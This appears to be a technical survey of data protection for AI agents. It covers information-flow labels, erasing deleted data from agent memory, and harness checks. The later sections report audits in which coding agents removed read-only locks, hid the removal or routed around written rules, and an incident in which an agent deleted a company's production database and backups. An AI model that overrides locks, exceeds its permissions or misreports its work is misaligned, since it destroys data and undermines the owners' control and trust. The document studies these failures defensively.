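Those ordinary tasks didn't require the agent to share anything sensitive, but Shim and colleagues also tested requests where the owner would agree and the agent should share the records. FlowSeal delivered only 32.7 per cent of those records, compared with 61.0 to 85.6 per cent for the other defences. The main reason was that its agent asked the owner for permission less often, and an authorisation rule is of limited use for legitimate sharing if the agent gives up before asking.

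Another of their experiments shows how much the agent's results depend on loosening labels. When they replaced all the separate model's answers with "blocked", the agent completed none of the ordinary tasks. Nothing could be released because all the recipients were unknown and the owners in the simulation ignored requests for permission. When they replaced the answers with "safe", the agent completed 79.4 per cent of the tasks but leaked 24.9 per cent of the sensitive items under attack.

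### Conservative or permissive labels

The best argument for conservative labels is that attackers choose their inputs. If the original labels are right, a rule that counts every input still works when an attacker has written one of the inputs to defeat it. A miss rate of 1 per cent is an average over calls similar to those used to set the threshold, and an attacker has a strong incentive to find a different kind of call.

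Misses also accumulate as the agent makes derivatives of derivatives. Suppose an agent writes ten summaries, each from the one before, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of losing the salary label. The chance that the last summary has lost it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6 per cent. Later checks that rely on the label will not stop a file that has lost it.

Supporters of permissive labels can reply that people will turn off a system that blocks half their work, and the results for SPA make this a serious concern. On this view, an agent that misses one flow in a hundred is safer than one that misses none but gets turned off.

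Both arguments seem right, but the choice is often avoidable. Hiding untrusted text, running the model again on fewer documents and asking the user to endorse a source all make the agent more useful without removing a label from anything that influenced the output. Siddiqui and colleagues mention an even simpler method. When the readers are known in advance, the agent can leave out documents they aren't allowed to see, such as payroll.csv when it writes the staff newsletter.

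Where none of this is enough, a tool such as Sightline could reasonably remove labels that appear unnecessary if a mistake would do little harm, as when the agent drafts a note that will stay in the finance department. A summary of salaries that is about to leave the company should keep every label.

### No availability labels or edit locks

None of these systems has an availability label or an edit lock. FIDES and SPA track confidentiality and integrity, FlowSeal tracks confidentiality, and Sightline's agent test used an integrity rule. The method of Siddiqui and colleagues can also work with other kinds of label, and one of their examples records a document's age. Such a label could help an agent recognise an outdated backup, but it wouldn't show whether the backup was the last good copy.

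Integrity checks protect backups from outsiders. If an e-mail contains an instruction to delete last night's backup of payroll.csv, FIDES blocks the deletion, because its test rules allow the agent to delete files only in a trusted conversation. But if the user asks the agent to free disk space and the agent chooses to delete the backup, the deletion passes both the integrity and confidentiality checks, even if payroll.csv is already damaged. It passes because nothing untrusted influenced the choice and no data went to anyone.

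The same is true of an edit lock. If the agent misunderstands a trusted request and changes payroll.csv, its integrity label doesn't cause FIDES to block the change. The test rules for adding text to a file are looser still. They allow it even in an untrusted conversation, as long as the file's readers may see the text and the text contains no untrusted link. SPA can run a tool in a container with a read-only file system, which limits the damage a faulty tool can do to the computer but doesn't lock a particular file the user has named. SPA's integrity rules apply to whole tools, so a rule strict enough to stop the agent writing to payroll.csv would also stop it writing to the test duplicate.

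A third label that spreads in the same way wouldn't solve this, because an edit lock should stay with one file, and whether a backup is expendable depends on the other copies. Both need a check when the agent acts. FIDES and FlowSeal already stop each relevant tool call for inspection, so a developer could add these checks there. Before a write, the program would follow any links and check whether the real file is on a list of locked files. Before a deletion, it would confirm that enough good copies would remain on hosts that don't fail together. Until someone builds and tests such checks, a low attack success rate on AgentDojo is no reason to trust an agent with a locked file or the only backup.

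## Experiments on deleted information that survives in agent memory

Labels like those in FIDES control where information may go next, but they don't remove what an agent already holds. An employee may want information removed after pasting a salary table into a chat by mistake, or after telling an assistant about an illness and later regretting it. The legal right to erasure covers some of these cases, and in others the user just asks the agent to forget. In 2026, several research groups tested how much an agent can still reveal after it deletes the message the user pointed to.

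### Memories written from memories

Developers give agents a long-term memory by storing text outside the language model and adding relevant pieces to later prompts. The model writes much of that text. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) describe the usual cycle in *Forget the Lineage*. When new messages arrive, the software searches the store for related memories and shows them to the model along with the messages. The model then writes new memories, such as a summary of the session or a list of facts about the user. The software computes an embedding of each new memory and adds it to a search index. Later searches return these memories, and the model writes more from them. In one experiment, a small model wrote 967 memories this way from 2,795 turns of conversation.

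Ameur and colleagues give the example of a user, Alice, who tells her agent her new door code. By nightfall the agent has put the code into a daily summary and a separate note, and a week later it uses the summary to write a profile of her. If Alice asks the agent to forget her message and it deletes only that message, the code is still in the note, the summary and the profile. It may also be in the search index, in disk space that the database has freed but not overwritten, and in last night's backup.

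Commercial assistants have similar gaps. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) shows a case in which Microsoft's Copilot removed a fact from its saved memories, replied that it would not retain it, and then mentioned it again because the fact was still in the chat history. Google's Gemini lets users delete single prompts but keeps later replies that drew on them. Ameur and colleagues read the code of mem0, a popular open-source memory program, and found that deleting a memory copies its text into a history file.

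### AfterDeleteBench

Leftover text in a file doesn't prove that an agent will reveal it. *AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents reveal deleted information, using pairs of agents with the same model, settings and background records. One agent received a message containing an invented secret, built its memory and then deleted the message. The other received a neutral message and went through the same steps. A tester then asked each agent for the secret, and only an exact match counted. The second agent had never seen the secret, so its results show how often guessing would succeed.

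With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, one direct question recovered the secret in 136 of 200 cases (68 per cent). On a second set of 200 cases with different templates and vocabulary, the rate was 64 per cent. The control agents never produced a secret in either set. When the memory held only raw messages, deleting the message left nothing for the question to recover, so the leak came from the summaries.

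The benchmark's software made those summaries by joining the stored messages word for word, so the first experiment shows that an agent will read out a copy that the deletion missed. In a second experiment, each secret consisted of a region, a word and a number, which the memory stored separately, along with a public rule for joining them. None of the 1,248 memory states that the models saw contained the whole secret. The models still revealed it in response to a single question in 62 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the test set. On one set, Qwen succeeded more often with the separate parts (82 per cent) than with a complete copy (54 per cent).

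This result doesn't show how often real memories contain all the parts of a secret. In the first experiment, no tester recovered a secret that was spread over several records. The second experiment made reconstruction easier by supplying every part and the rule.

When the researchers left out the number, no model produced the whole secret. In most cases, though, the models still revealed the region and the word, so an attacker would only have to guess the number.

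Saleh and colleagues also tried deleting by provenance, using software that recorded which messages each summary came from. When the software deleted a message, it removed every summary with a recorded link to that message and rebuilt the summary from the remaining messages. After this, no question recovered a secret, and in the experiment with separate parts, the replies didn't contain any of the parts. This result was almost guaranteed by the design, since the software made every summary itself and its provenance record was complete. The experiment shows that the method works when the record is right, but records in real systems may be wrong or incomplete.

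A filter that stopped the agent from saving the exact secret again was much less useful. It did not affect the summaries already in memory, and a fresh session still produced the secret in 68 per cent of cases on one set and 64 per cent on the other.

A low score can also be misleading. In one test, the models Mistral and Phi-3 scored zero because they were told to answer in a different format from the one the scoring program was written for. Mistral's replies contained the secret in 77 of 104 cases, and Phi-3's in 78. Anyone auditing a deletion should therefore keep the raw replies and read some of them.

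AfterDeleteBench is limited mainly by its synthetic secrets, its small and now old models, and its complete provenance records. In *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) used newer models, including GPT-5.6-Luna, and more realistic memory. They put 135 requests to forget into long synthetic conversations and tested six memory systems. To pass, an agent had to stop revealing the fact it was asked to forget, even when a tester tried to trick it, while still remembering unrelated facts and learning similar new ones. The best system passed on two of the 135 requests, and most passed on none.

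That is a demanding standard, but the partial results were poor too. With GPT-5.6-Luna, the six systems correctly forgot between 8.5 and 37.9 per cent of what users asked them to forget. The simplest system stored the request to forget as another message. LangMem, which forgot the most, also lost facts that nobody had asked it to delete, including the user's street address.

Requests to replace a fact went better. With the two newer models, every system gave the new value at least 61.9 per cent of the time, although attacks usually still extracted the old value. That may be enough if Alice has moved house and only needs the agent to use her new address for post, but it isn't enough if she wants nobody to learn where she used to live.

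### What an erasure has to cover

Ohrimenko defines deletion by looking at what the model read. When the model writes a reply, every message in its prompt may have influenced that reply, and the reply may influence later ones in turn. Let Dep(m) be the set containing message m and everything it may have influenced, directly or through a chain of replies. Deleting m from a history H should leave a history H′ such that

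H′ ∩ Dep(m) = ∅ and H′ ∪ Dep(m) = H.

The first condition requires an agent to delete everything that m may have influenced. The second requires it to keep everything else, so it can't comply by wiping its whole memory.

In Ohrimenko's example, a user says in message 1 that they live in Paris, and the assistant acknowledges this in message 2. The assistant's replies in messages 4 and 8 use the location without naming the city. Searching for "Paris" finds only messages 1 and 2, but a reader could work out the location from the other two. The definition removes all four. This applies the join rule to deletion, since a reply inherits the restriction from everything in its prompt, whether or not the model used it.

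Ohrimenko's program, DeLLM, records which messages go into each prompt and follows those links when a user asks to delete something. It also limits each prompt to the five most relevant earlier messages, because if every prompt contained the previous exchange, deleting one message would mean deleting every reply after it.

Ohrimenko tested this on facts about 100 invented people, using two small OpenAI models. Before deletion, the agent answered every question about the facts correctly. After DeLLM deleted the facts, the agent answered 2.5 per cent correctly, close to the 1 to 2 per cent that a model with no memory got by guessing. An ordinary agent that was only asked to forget still answered at least 96 per cent correctly. DeLLM's accuracy on the facts users wanted to keep stayed at 100 per cent.

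Deleting messages by their similarity to the request did worse than DeLLM. On a smaller sample, one setting left 9 per cent of the facts meant to be forgotten recoverable and reduced accuracy on the other facts to 86 per cent. A setting that deleted as thoroughly as DeLLM reduced that accuracy to about 26 per cent.

Deleted information may still influence an agent even when its stored memory contains no trace of the original words. Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Without Restarting*, require an agent to behave as if it had never seen the deleted information. After a user withdrew a preference, the researchers removed it from the source text, but the agent's own summary had already paraphrased it. The agent still acted on the preference in 80 per cent of test runs, without ever printing it. Label checks alone didn't help either, since an agent with information-flow control leaked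 as often as one that had made no attempt to forget.

So when a user orders information erased to keep it confidential, the erasure has to cover anything derived from that information, even if no verbatim copy is left. If someone tells an agent to erase payroll.csv because nobody should know the salaries, the agent must also erase the duplicate, the summary of pay by team, and any notes and embeddings made from them.

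Ohrimenko's definition also covers derivatives that reveal nothing, such as a reply about the weather written while the salary table was in the prompt. She suggests showing the user the full list of derivatives, and why each is on it, before deleting them. The user could then keep the harmless ones, which amounts to declassifying them. That seems sensible for a short list, but few people will read one with hundreds of entries.

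### Erasing a line of descent

Cryptographic erasure means storing data in encrypted form and destroying the key when the data has to go. The usual version gives each item its own key. Ameur and colleagues point out that this erases Alice's message but leaves the summary readable, because the summary has a separate key. Their system, LinEra, instead computes each memory's key from the keys of the memories it came from. For a memory d with sources p₁, …, pₘ,

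key(d) = H(key(p₁), …, key(pₘ), r(d)),

where H is a function that nobody can practically reverse and r(d) is a value computed from a master secret. The key of an original message is simply its own value r.

To forget a message, LinEra replaces the master secret with a new version that can still compute every such value except that message's. Nobody with the new version can compute the message's key, or the key of anything made from it. In Alice's case, the note, the summary and the profile become unreadable at once, without the software having to find them.

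The method depends on recording the right sources for each memory. Ameur and colleagues' "sound rule" records everything that was in the prompt when the model wrote the memory. They prove that, if the original inputs are independent of one another, only items recorded as descending from a message can depend on its content. They compared this rule with a looser one that records only the three items in the prompt most similar to the new memory.

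The researchers planted secrets such as door codes in long conversations and then asked each system to forget them. The attacker had every file and the current keys. The table shows how many secrets leaked.

| Method | Smaller model, 35 secrets | Larger model, 71 secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion | 35 | 70 |
| Separate key for each item | 22 | 67 |
| LinEra, three most similar sources | 3 | 13 |
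| LinEra, everything in the prompt | 0 | 0 |

These counts include cases where the attacker learned only the topic, such as that someone had a new door code. With separate keys, the attacker could read the exact secret in 14 of the 22 leaks with the smaller model and 60 of the 67 with the larger one. The looser LinEra rule leaked only topics. A leaked topic may not matter much for a door code, but for a medical record the topic may be the secret. These results favour conservative labels for erasure, because one missed source can leave a descendant readable.

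However, the conservative rule erases a lot, because a memory written from f turns survives only if the user forgets none of them. If users forget a random share p of all turns, the memory's chance of survival is about (1 − p)ᶠ. When they forget 1 per cent of turns, the chance of erasure is about 3.9 per cent (1 − 0.99⁴) for a memory written from four turns and 63 per cent for one written from a hundred.

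With the larger model, forgetting 1 per cent of turns erased 73.0 per cent of the memories when the model summarised whole sessions and read earlier summaries, but only 3.8 per cent when it took notes on four turns at a time.

Much of this loss is temporary if the original messages survive. On questions that relied on information nobody had asked to delete, the agent with session summaries scored 27.8 out of 100 before the deletion and 13.8 after it. Its score rose to 27.9 after the model rewrote the lost memories from the remaining turns. The agent with four-turn notes started at 31.8 and fell only to 30.7. Developers who expect deletion requests should therefore have agents take notes on short stretches of conversation.

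LinEra can't erase what the language model learned in training or copies that someone took before the deletion request. If Alice repeats her door code in a second message, LinEra doesn't erase that message unless she asks the agent to forget it too. It also leaves the provenance record readable, so an attacker can see that a forgotten message existed and how many memories came from it.

### Erasure and backups

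A company keeps last night's backup so that it can restore the agent's memory if a disk fails, but the backup still contains anything users have asked the agent to forget since then, such as Alice's door code. Deleting the backup would help keep the code secret but leave everyone else's data with one fewer copy. Editing it may be impossible if the company keeps backups on media it can't rewrite. If the company leaves the backup alone, a thief who gets hold of it can read the code, and restoring from it will put the code back in the agent's memory.

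Deleted information can also survive in search indexes. Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) found in *Ghost Vectors* that several databases only mark embeddings as deleted, leaving them on disk and in backups. The researchers could reconstruct some of the original content from these embeddings.

Cryptographic erasure largely resolves this conflict. If the backups contain only encrypted memories, destroying the key to one memory makes it unreadable in every backup, and the company can still restore the rest. Losing a decryption key normally threatens availability, but here the company wants the data to be unavailable. Each memory needs its own key, because if one key encrypted the whole backup, destroying it to erase Alice's door code would make everyone's data unreadable.

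The company needs a backup of LinEra's master secret, because losing the only copy would make the whole memory unreadable. But a backup made before Alice's deletion request can still decrypt her message, and Ameur and colleagues' proof covers only attackers who never obtained an old version of the secret. The company must therefore replace every copy of the master secret after each deletion request.

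This is much easier than changing the backups. The master secret took up about 95 kilobytes after 100 requests. A company with thirty nightly backups and two copies of the secret would replace two small files and leave the backups unchanged. The company would have to keep the secret out of the backups, since otherwise each backup would contain the key to its own contents.

Chakraborttii and colleagues recovered no personal details from encrypted embeddings after discarding the key. However, they warn that an ordinary database deletion can leave the key on the disk.

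Audit logs create a similar conflict. In *Always-On Agents*, a survey of agents with persistent memory, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) note that a log nobody can alter is good evidence of what happened, but its entries can't be erased on request. Encrypting the sensitive part of each entry under its own key would let the company keep the log intact and make that part unreadable by deleting the key.

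### Missing records and mixed summaries

Much of the information derived from a deleted source can stay in use if the provenance record, which tracks what was derived from what, has even small gaps. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that first withdraws everything derived from a deleted or corrected source and then rebuilds what it can. With a complete record, none of the affected items stayed in use, compared with 69.8 to 94.3 per cent in six existing memory systems. When Zhao and colleagues removed links from the record at random, losing 1 per cent of the links left 17.7 per cent of the affected items in use, and losing 5 per cent left 61.8 per cent.

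These figures are about what we would expect if a chain of 19 links connected each item to its source and any missing link hid the item. The chance that a chain has at least one missing link is 1 − 0.99¹⁹, or 17 per cent, when 1 per cent of links are missing, and 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or 62 per cent, when 5 per cent are. Even a record that is 99 per cent complete may therefore be a poor basis for telling a user that their data is gone.

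With no record, an agent could search for similar text, but it is hard to choose a similarity threshold. Ohrimenko tried one threshold on two sets of conversations. Afterwards the agent could still answer 40 per cent of the questions about deleted facts in one set and about 80 per cent in the other.

When material was recorded is a safer guide to whether it contains traces of a deleted secret than how closely it resembles the secret. Yao and colleagues prove that, unless the software can tell which parts of its prompt and memory a model used, only material from before the secret arrived is certain to be free of it. Their method returns the agent to its state just before the secret arrived and replays the later inputs without it. If the secret arrived at step τ of a T-step session, this takes T − τ + 1 steps, so a secret that arrived at step 90 of 100 requires repeating 11 steps. In their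 tests, the results were indistinguishable from those of restarting the whole session, and the agent processed up to nine times less text.

Replaying suits a secret pasted a few minutes ago. If the secret was pasted last spring, the agent would have to repeat months of work, and the company would need to have kept both the inputs and an earlier saved state. Replaying also can't recall an e-mail the agent has already sent.

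A summary that mixes many sources needs different treatment, because deleting it loses information that nobody asked to erase. Ohrimenko recommends rebuilding it from the sources that remain, as AfterDeleteBench and LinEra also do. A company that discarded the original messages after the agent summarised them can't do this, so it must either delete the whole summary or keep one that may contain the secret. Editing only the sentence that mentions the secret may leave a paraphrase of it elsewhere in the summary.

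When an agent rebuilds a summary to remove someone's data, it should also make the old version unreadable everywhere, including in backups, before it releases the new one. Suppose Dana asks the company to erase her salary, and the agent recalculates the average for her team of forty without her. Anyone who finds both averages can work out her salary.

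## Audits of coding agents facing a read-only file

An edit lock stays on one file, unlike a request to erase information, and the label-checking agents described earlier could not enforce one. People often make the file read-only and expect the agent to stop when it gets an error. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) tested whether three coding agents stop.

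### The audits and their results

Models increasingly recognise artificial tests and change their behaviour in them, so Lim and Neo started from 100 real sessions in SWE-Chat, a public collection of recorded sessions between programmers and coding agents. They cut each session off partway through, then had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 each continue all 100. Another model, the auditor, wrote the user's next messages and made up the result of every command the agents ran.

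In the locked-file scenario, the auditor chose a change that the user might want next and that required editing one particular file. It discussed the change with the agent and asked for it. When the agent tried to edit the file, the auditor returned an error showing that the file was read-only. The user never explained the lock. A judge model then decided whether the agent had tried to get past the protection, whether or not it succeeded.

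The judge found a breach in 87 to 94 of the 100 sessions, depending on the model, with GPT-5.6 Terra the highest. In another scenario, where the same agents could use a colleague's login after the computer rejected their own, they did so in only 1 to 6 sessions in 100, though in some sessions they never came across the login.

A read-only error doesn't show why a file is locked. Permissions are sometimes wrong by accident, and a user who has just asked for a change might be glad if the agent fixed them. That can't explain every breach, because in one session GPT-5.6 Terra correctly identified the lock as deliberate, removed it, and continued for about sixty more messages without telling the user.

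To reduce the ambiguity, Lim and Neo reran the same sessions with a rule in the project's instructions that the agent must not edit read-only files or change their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro then committed no breaches, and Kimi K3 committed 13. In one of those sessions, K3 called the rule "a hard constraint" and then wrote that it needed to work around it.

Most of the breaches without the rule were mild. On a separate scale from 1 to 10 for how far an agent overstepped, all three models averaged just under 1.8. With the rule, the average fell to 1.15 for GPT-5.6 Terra and 1.26 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. K3's average rose from 1.78 to 1.89 even though it committed far fewer breaches, probably because crossing an explicit limit scores about 8 under the scoring guide. If 13 of 100 sessions scored 8 and the rest scored 1, the average would be 1.91.

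The wording of a rule may matter as much as its presence. *Door's Locked, Try the Window* (Agrawal, Gil and Scheurer, 2026), which inspired the locked-file scenario, tested older models with real tools and real file permissions. When the file containing the bug was locked, the agents got around the lock in 89 to 100 per cent of runs. Telling them not to edit read-only files made no difference to the two Claude models. They often left the locked file alone but made programs use different code, reasoning that this wasn't editing. Only instructions to stop and report the problem brought the rate to zero for all three models.

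### How far to trust the figures

The auditor invented the tool results, so no real file was locked or changed. This matters less for counting attempts than for judging what damage they would do. Agrawal and colleagues found high rates with real permissions, which also suggests that the simulation didn't create the problem. The sessions seem to have been fairly convincing. No agent stated outright that it was in a test, although K3 raised the possibility in one locked-file session that the lock was part of a test or sandbox.

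A greater concern is that DeepSeek V4 Flash served as both auditor and judge, and a close relative, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was among the models tested. A bias or weakness shared by the two could have affected V4 Pro's results. The comparison between K3 and GPT-5.6 Terra is less likely to be affected, since neither is a DeepSeek model.

Lim and Neo had a human annotator review only ten of the 600 locked-file sessions, without seeing the judge's verdicts. The annotator agreed with the judge on eight and couldn't decide the other two. This agreement rules out a very inaccurate judge, but one that was right only three times in four would still agree on all eight about one time in ten (0.75⁸).

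The audits may overstate how often K3 breaks a written rule in normal use. All the original sessions came from Claude Code, so each model took over work that a different model had begun. Moonshot AI warns in its launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), that output may become highly unstable when someone switches a session to K3 partway through. However, Moonshot AI also lists "excessive proactiveness" among K3's limitations and advises developers to write explicit limits into the agent's instructions. Lim and Neo did this, which prevented most but not all of the breaches.

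Even the two results of zero breaches leave some doubt, because a model that breached the rule in 3 per cent of such sessions would still show no breaches in about one in twenty runs of 100 sessions.

### Drafts and substitutes

These figures also depend on what counts as a breach. The judge followed a written rubric that covers much more than whether the file changed. The rubric allows an agent to investigate the lock, report it and stop, or ask the user to unlock the file. The agent may also edit unprotected files that the task legitimately needs, or write the intended change in a separate file if it leaves the original alone and clearly marks the draft as not applied.

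Suppose a user asks an agent to enter a raise and the agent finds that payroll.csv is locked. It copies the file and enters the raise in the copy. The rubric would then give these verdicts:

| What the agent does with the edited copy | Does the content of payroll.csv change? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps it separate and reports that the raise is not applied | No | Allowed |
| Keeps it separate and reports the raise as done | No | Breach |
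| Puts it in the place of payroll.csv | Yes | Breach |

An edit lock on payroll.csv lets the agent edit a duplicate, but it protects both the file's contents and its role as the authoritative copy. An agent that replaces the file with its own version breaks the lock, even if it keeps the original, unaltered, under another name. Biba's strict policy similarly forbids copying the edited figures back into the original.

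Reporting an unapplied raise as done is a less obvious breach, because the files on the disk are the same as when the agent reports honestly. The false report is dishonest, or at least careless, and it can also undermine the lock by leading people to rely on figures that nobody with authority over payroll.csv has accepted. A manager who believes the raise is in place might confirm it to the employee, or send the edited copy to the pension provider as the current table.

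Under the rubric, an agent that removes a lock commits a breach even if it later admits this or restores the lock. The rubric does allow an honestly marked draft. Lim and Neo describe a file protection as "a statement about who may change what", and an honest draft leaves that decision to the person with the authority to make it. An agent that removes the lock has already taken the decision away from that person by the time it confesses.

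A user who approved the raise before anyone knew the file was locked agreed to change the figures, not to remove a safeguard, so that approval isn't enough for the agent to override the lock. If the user learns of the lock and then unlocks the file, the agent may edit it.

### A change moved to another file

In one of its 13 breaches under the written rule, K3 first tried to change the lock itself, which was a breach whatever happened next. It then reread the project's guidelines, left the locked file untouched, and decided to put its updated display code in dashboard.go, a file it was allowed to edit. That decision would be hard to classify on its own.

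There is a reasonable case for allowing the change to dashboard.go, since the rule protected particular files and this wasn't one of them. Programmers can often put a feature in several places, and the lock's owner may prefer one that leaves the protected file alone. The rubric allows edits to other files that the task legitimately needs. A stricter rule could stop an agent from doing almost anything near a locked file, because most parts of a program affect one another.

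But if the new code takes over a job that the locked file used to do, the program's behaviour changes without the consent of whoever controls that file. This is substitution, even if the locked file stays intact, because the program no longer relies on it for that job. For example, in another session, this time without the written rule, K3 rebuilt a locked file's functions elsewhere and tried to make the existing code use its version.

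A similar problem arises in a payroll office whose payment software adds the amounts in adjustments.csv to the salaries in payroll.csv. An agent that can't edit payroll.csv could enter a raise as an adjustment instead. If the office normally records approved one-off bonuses in adjustments.csv, entering one there is ordinary work. Entering a permanent raise there would change someone's salary without the approval that the lock on payroll.csv was meant to require.

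The test should be whether people and programs still rely on the locked file for everything they used it for before. K3 described its code as "updated", which suggests that it was replacing existing behaviour and would fail this test, but the word isn't conclusive. Either way, K3 should have told the user about the lock before choosing another place for the change. The user could probably have settled the question in one message.

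### Checking that a locked file is unchanged

An agent's own report is weak evidence that a read-only file has not been changed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied public reports of agents misusing files. In 68 per cent of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. The harness, the software that runs the agent and carries out its tool calls, should therefore check the file.

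In a basic check, the harness hashes each protected file before the agent starts and stores the results where the agent can't write. It hashes the files again when the agent finishes. If a file's hash has changed, the harness reports a violation and restores the file from a clean copy.

*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark where agents try to improve machine-learning programs, uses a check of this kind. An agent may modify only listed files, so everything else is protected by default, including the scripts that score its work. After each run, the harness checks that the protected files and the project's version history are intact. If they aren't, it records a violation and undoes the change. Protecting the history matters because an agent that could rewrite it could make an altered file look like the original.

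An agent can remove a file's read-only lock without changing its contents, so a harness should compare permissions as well as content hashes. If the agent unlocked payroll.csv and then left the figures alone, the hashes would match, but other programs could now change a file that the user still believes is locked. *EvoX* (2026) describes a test system that compares file permissions, the identity of the software environment and the contents of each task with a prepared configuration. A comparison made only at the end would still miss failed attempts and changes that the agent later reversed, so the harness also needs a log of the agent's actions.

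Comparing files also doesn't detect when a program is switched to a different copy. If the agent changes the payment software's settings to make the software read payroll_test.csv, the contents and permissions of payroll.csv still match the record. At first, Agrawal and colleagues' scoring program reported no changes in some runs where the agent had replaced what programs loaded, because the comparison didn't cover the replacement.

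A harness can reduce this risk by protecting both the file and the settings that select it. It can also record which file the payment software opens during a trial run, following any links to the actual file. Another method is to compare totals. If the salaries in payroll.csv add up to 2,000,000 and the software plans to pay 2,005,000, the extra 5,000 must come from somewhere else. It may be a legitimate bonus from adjustments.csv, so a mismatch is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove a breach.

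The check needs testing too. *EvoX* describes two controls for programs that score agents' work: a run that applies a known correct solution, which should pass, and a run that does nothing, which should earn no credit. A lock check could have similar controls. It should raise no alarm when a run changes nothing, and it should raise one when the developer deliberately points the payment software at another table.

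A harness can also protect the original by giving the agent a copy to change. In *Open Security Benchmark* (2026), which tests agents on security work, each task gets its own disposable copy of a database. The agent may run any database command, including writes, but its changes affect only that copy. This suits tests and investigations, where nobody needs to keep the changes.

When the user wants to keep some of an agent's changes, the harness can hold the changes for review. Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS that stores an agent's changes in a separate layer until the user accepts or rejects them. In 11 tests with hidden harmful side effects, the agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the harmful changes looked to the agent like part of the task, but the user could still reject them during review.

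That protection depends on the user noticing the change that matters. A new file name in the payment software's settings is easy to overlook among a hundred harmless edits, so the review should begin with any change to which file a program uses.

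## Incident reports: exposed copies and destroyed backups

The breaches in Lim and Neo's simulated audits damaged no real files. Incident reports describe real damage, but they are often less detailed and written by people with something at stake. They suggest three reasons why a protection fails for a copy or a backup. The rule may not mention copies, the agent may not know how the copies are related, or the system may not enforce the rule. These causes need different repairs. Rewording an instruction, for example, does little to help an agent that has mistaken one disk for another.

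### PocketOS

PocketOS is a small company whose software handles reservations, payments and vehicle records for car-rental businesses. According to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live production database on 24 April 2026. The database was hosted by the cloud provider Railway.

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane says the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment for testing changes, when it found that a credential didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, the virtual disk on which Railway stores a service's data. It found an API token, which works like a password for programs, in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it also gave access to everything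 else in the account. The agent used the token to send Railway one deletion request, and nine seconds later the production database and the backups on the same volume were gone.

Crane published two of the agent's instructions, as the agent quoted them afterwards: never guess, and never run destructive or irreversible commands in git, a program that tracks versions of files, unless the user explicitly asks for them. Neither mentions databases, volumes or backups. Taken literally, the git rule didn't cover deleting a volume, which isn't a git command, but a careful engineer would see that the rule was probably meant to prevent irreversible losses in general.

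Even a rule against deleting backups might not have helped. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. If so, it did not know that the volume held production data or backups, and would have seen no reason to apply the rule. It could have learned about the backups from Railway's documentation, which warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups.

That explanation comes from what Crane calls the agent's confession, which it wrote when he asked why it had deleted the volume. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises readers to treat the details with caution because the chatbot reported some of them itself. A language model can read the record of its earlier commands, but it generates its reasons when asked, and the wording of the question may influence them more than the actual cause of the action does. The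 agent wrote that it had violated every principle it was given, apparently including a rule about git commands that it hadn't literally broken.

Railway's own account agrees with Crane's on the command and the token, so those details are better established. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab also confirms that nobody had told the agent to delete a database.

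All three causes may have contributed, but the lack of enforcement is the clearest. If the token had worked only in staging, the request would have failed whatever the agent believed. Crane says Railway offered no such limits and that every token had full authority. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, including ones for a single environment, but concedes that Railway made the broadest kind the easiest to create. On either account, this token could delete production data, and Railway's software carried out the request without requiring confirmation.

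### What PocketOS got back

Reports differ on how much PocketOS lost, mostly because they describe different days. Just over 30 hours after the deletion, Crane wrote that his newest recoverable backup was three months old and that Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover anything more recent. PocketOS restored the old backup. On Saturday morning, customers were arriving to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping to rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation e-mails. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* describes this stage, when records were being rebuilt by hand and there was no easy way to recover the data.

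On 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the restoration as apparently complete, and Abdelwahab says the customer has all its data back. So the lasting loss was probably small, but the rule "do not let the database get lost" still failed for a weekend when the rental companies needed their bookings.

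Railway could do this because it keeps "disaster backups" away from its main site, whether or not a customer has set up backups. Abdelwahab adds that the deletion made the ordinary backups "look unavailable" in Railway's dashboard, while Crane believed they had been deleted along with the volume. Either way, Crane could not tell that weekend whether he had a recent copy.

After a Railway customer lost a volume on 13 April, an employee replied in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* that a deletion requested through the API was immediate and permanent. Another customer accidentally deleted data inside a database, leaving the volume in place, and asked for the same kind of recovery as PocketOS. The reply in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* was that the two situations were very different, because Railway had a snapshot it could use when someone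 deleted a whole volume. A backup that allows recovery from one kind of deletion may therefore not help with another.

Railway has since changed its API. *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that the company would hold volume deletions made through the API for 48 hours, as its dashboard already did, and Abdelwahab says that it now delays deleting the backups as well. The change is sensible because it doesn't depend on the agent understanding anything. But someone still has to notice in time, and if an agent deletes a volume at six on a Friday evening, the delay ends at six on Sunday evening, before most offices open. The delay also keeps the data in place for two days when a company deletes a volume to keep its contents secret.

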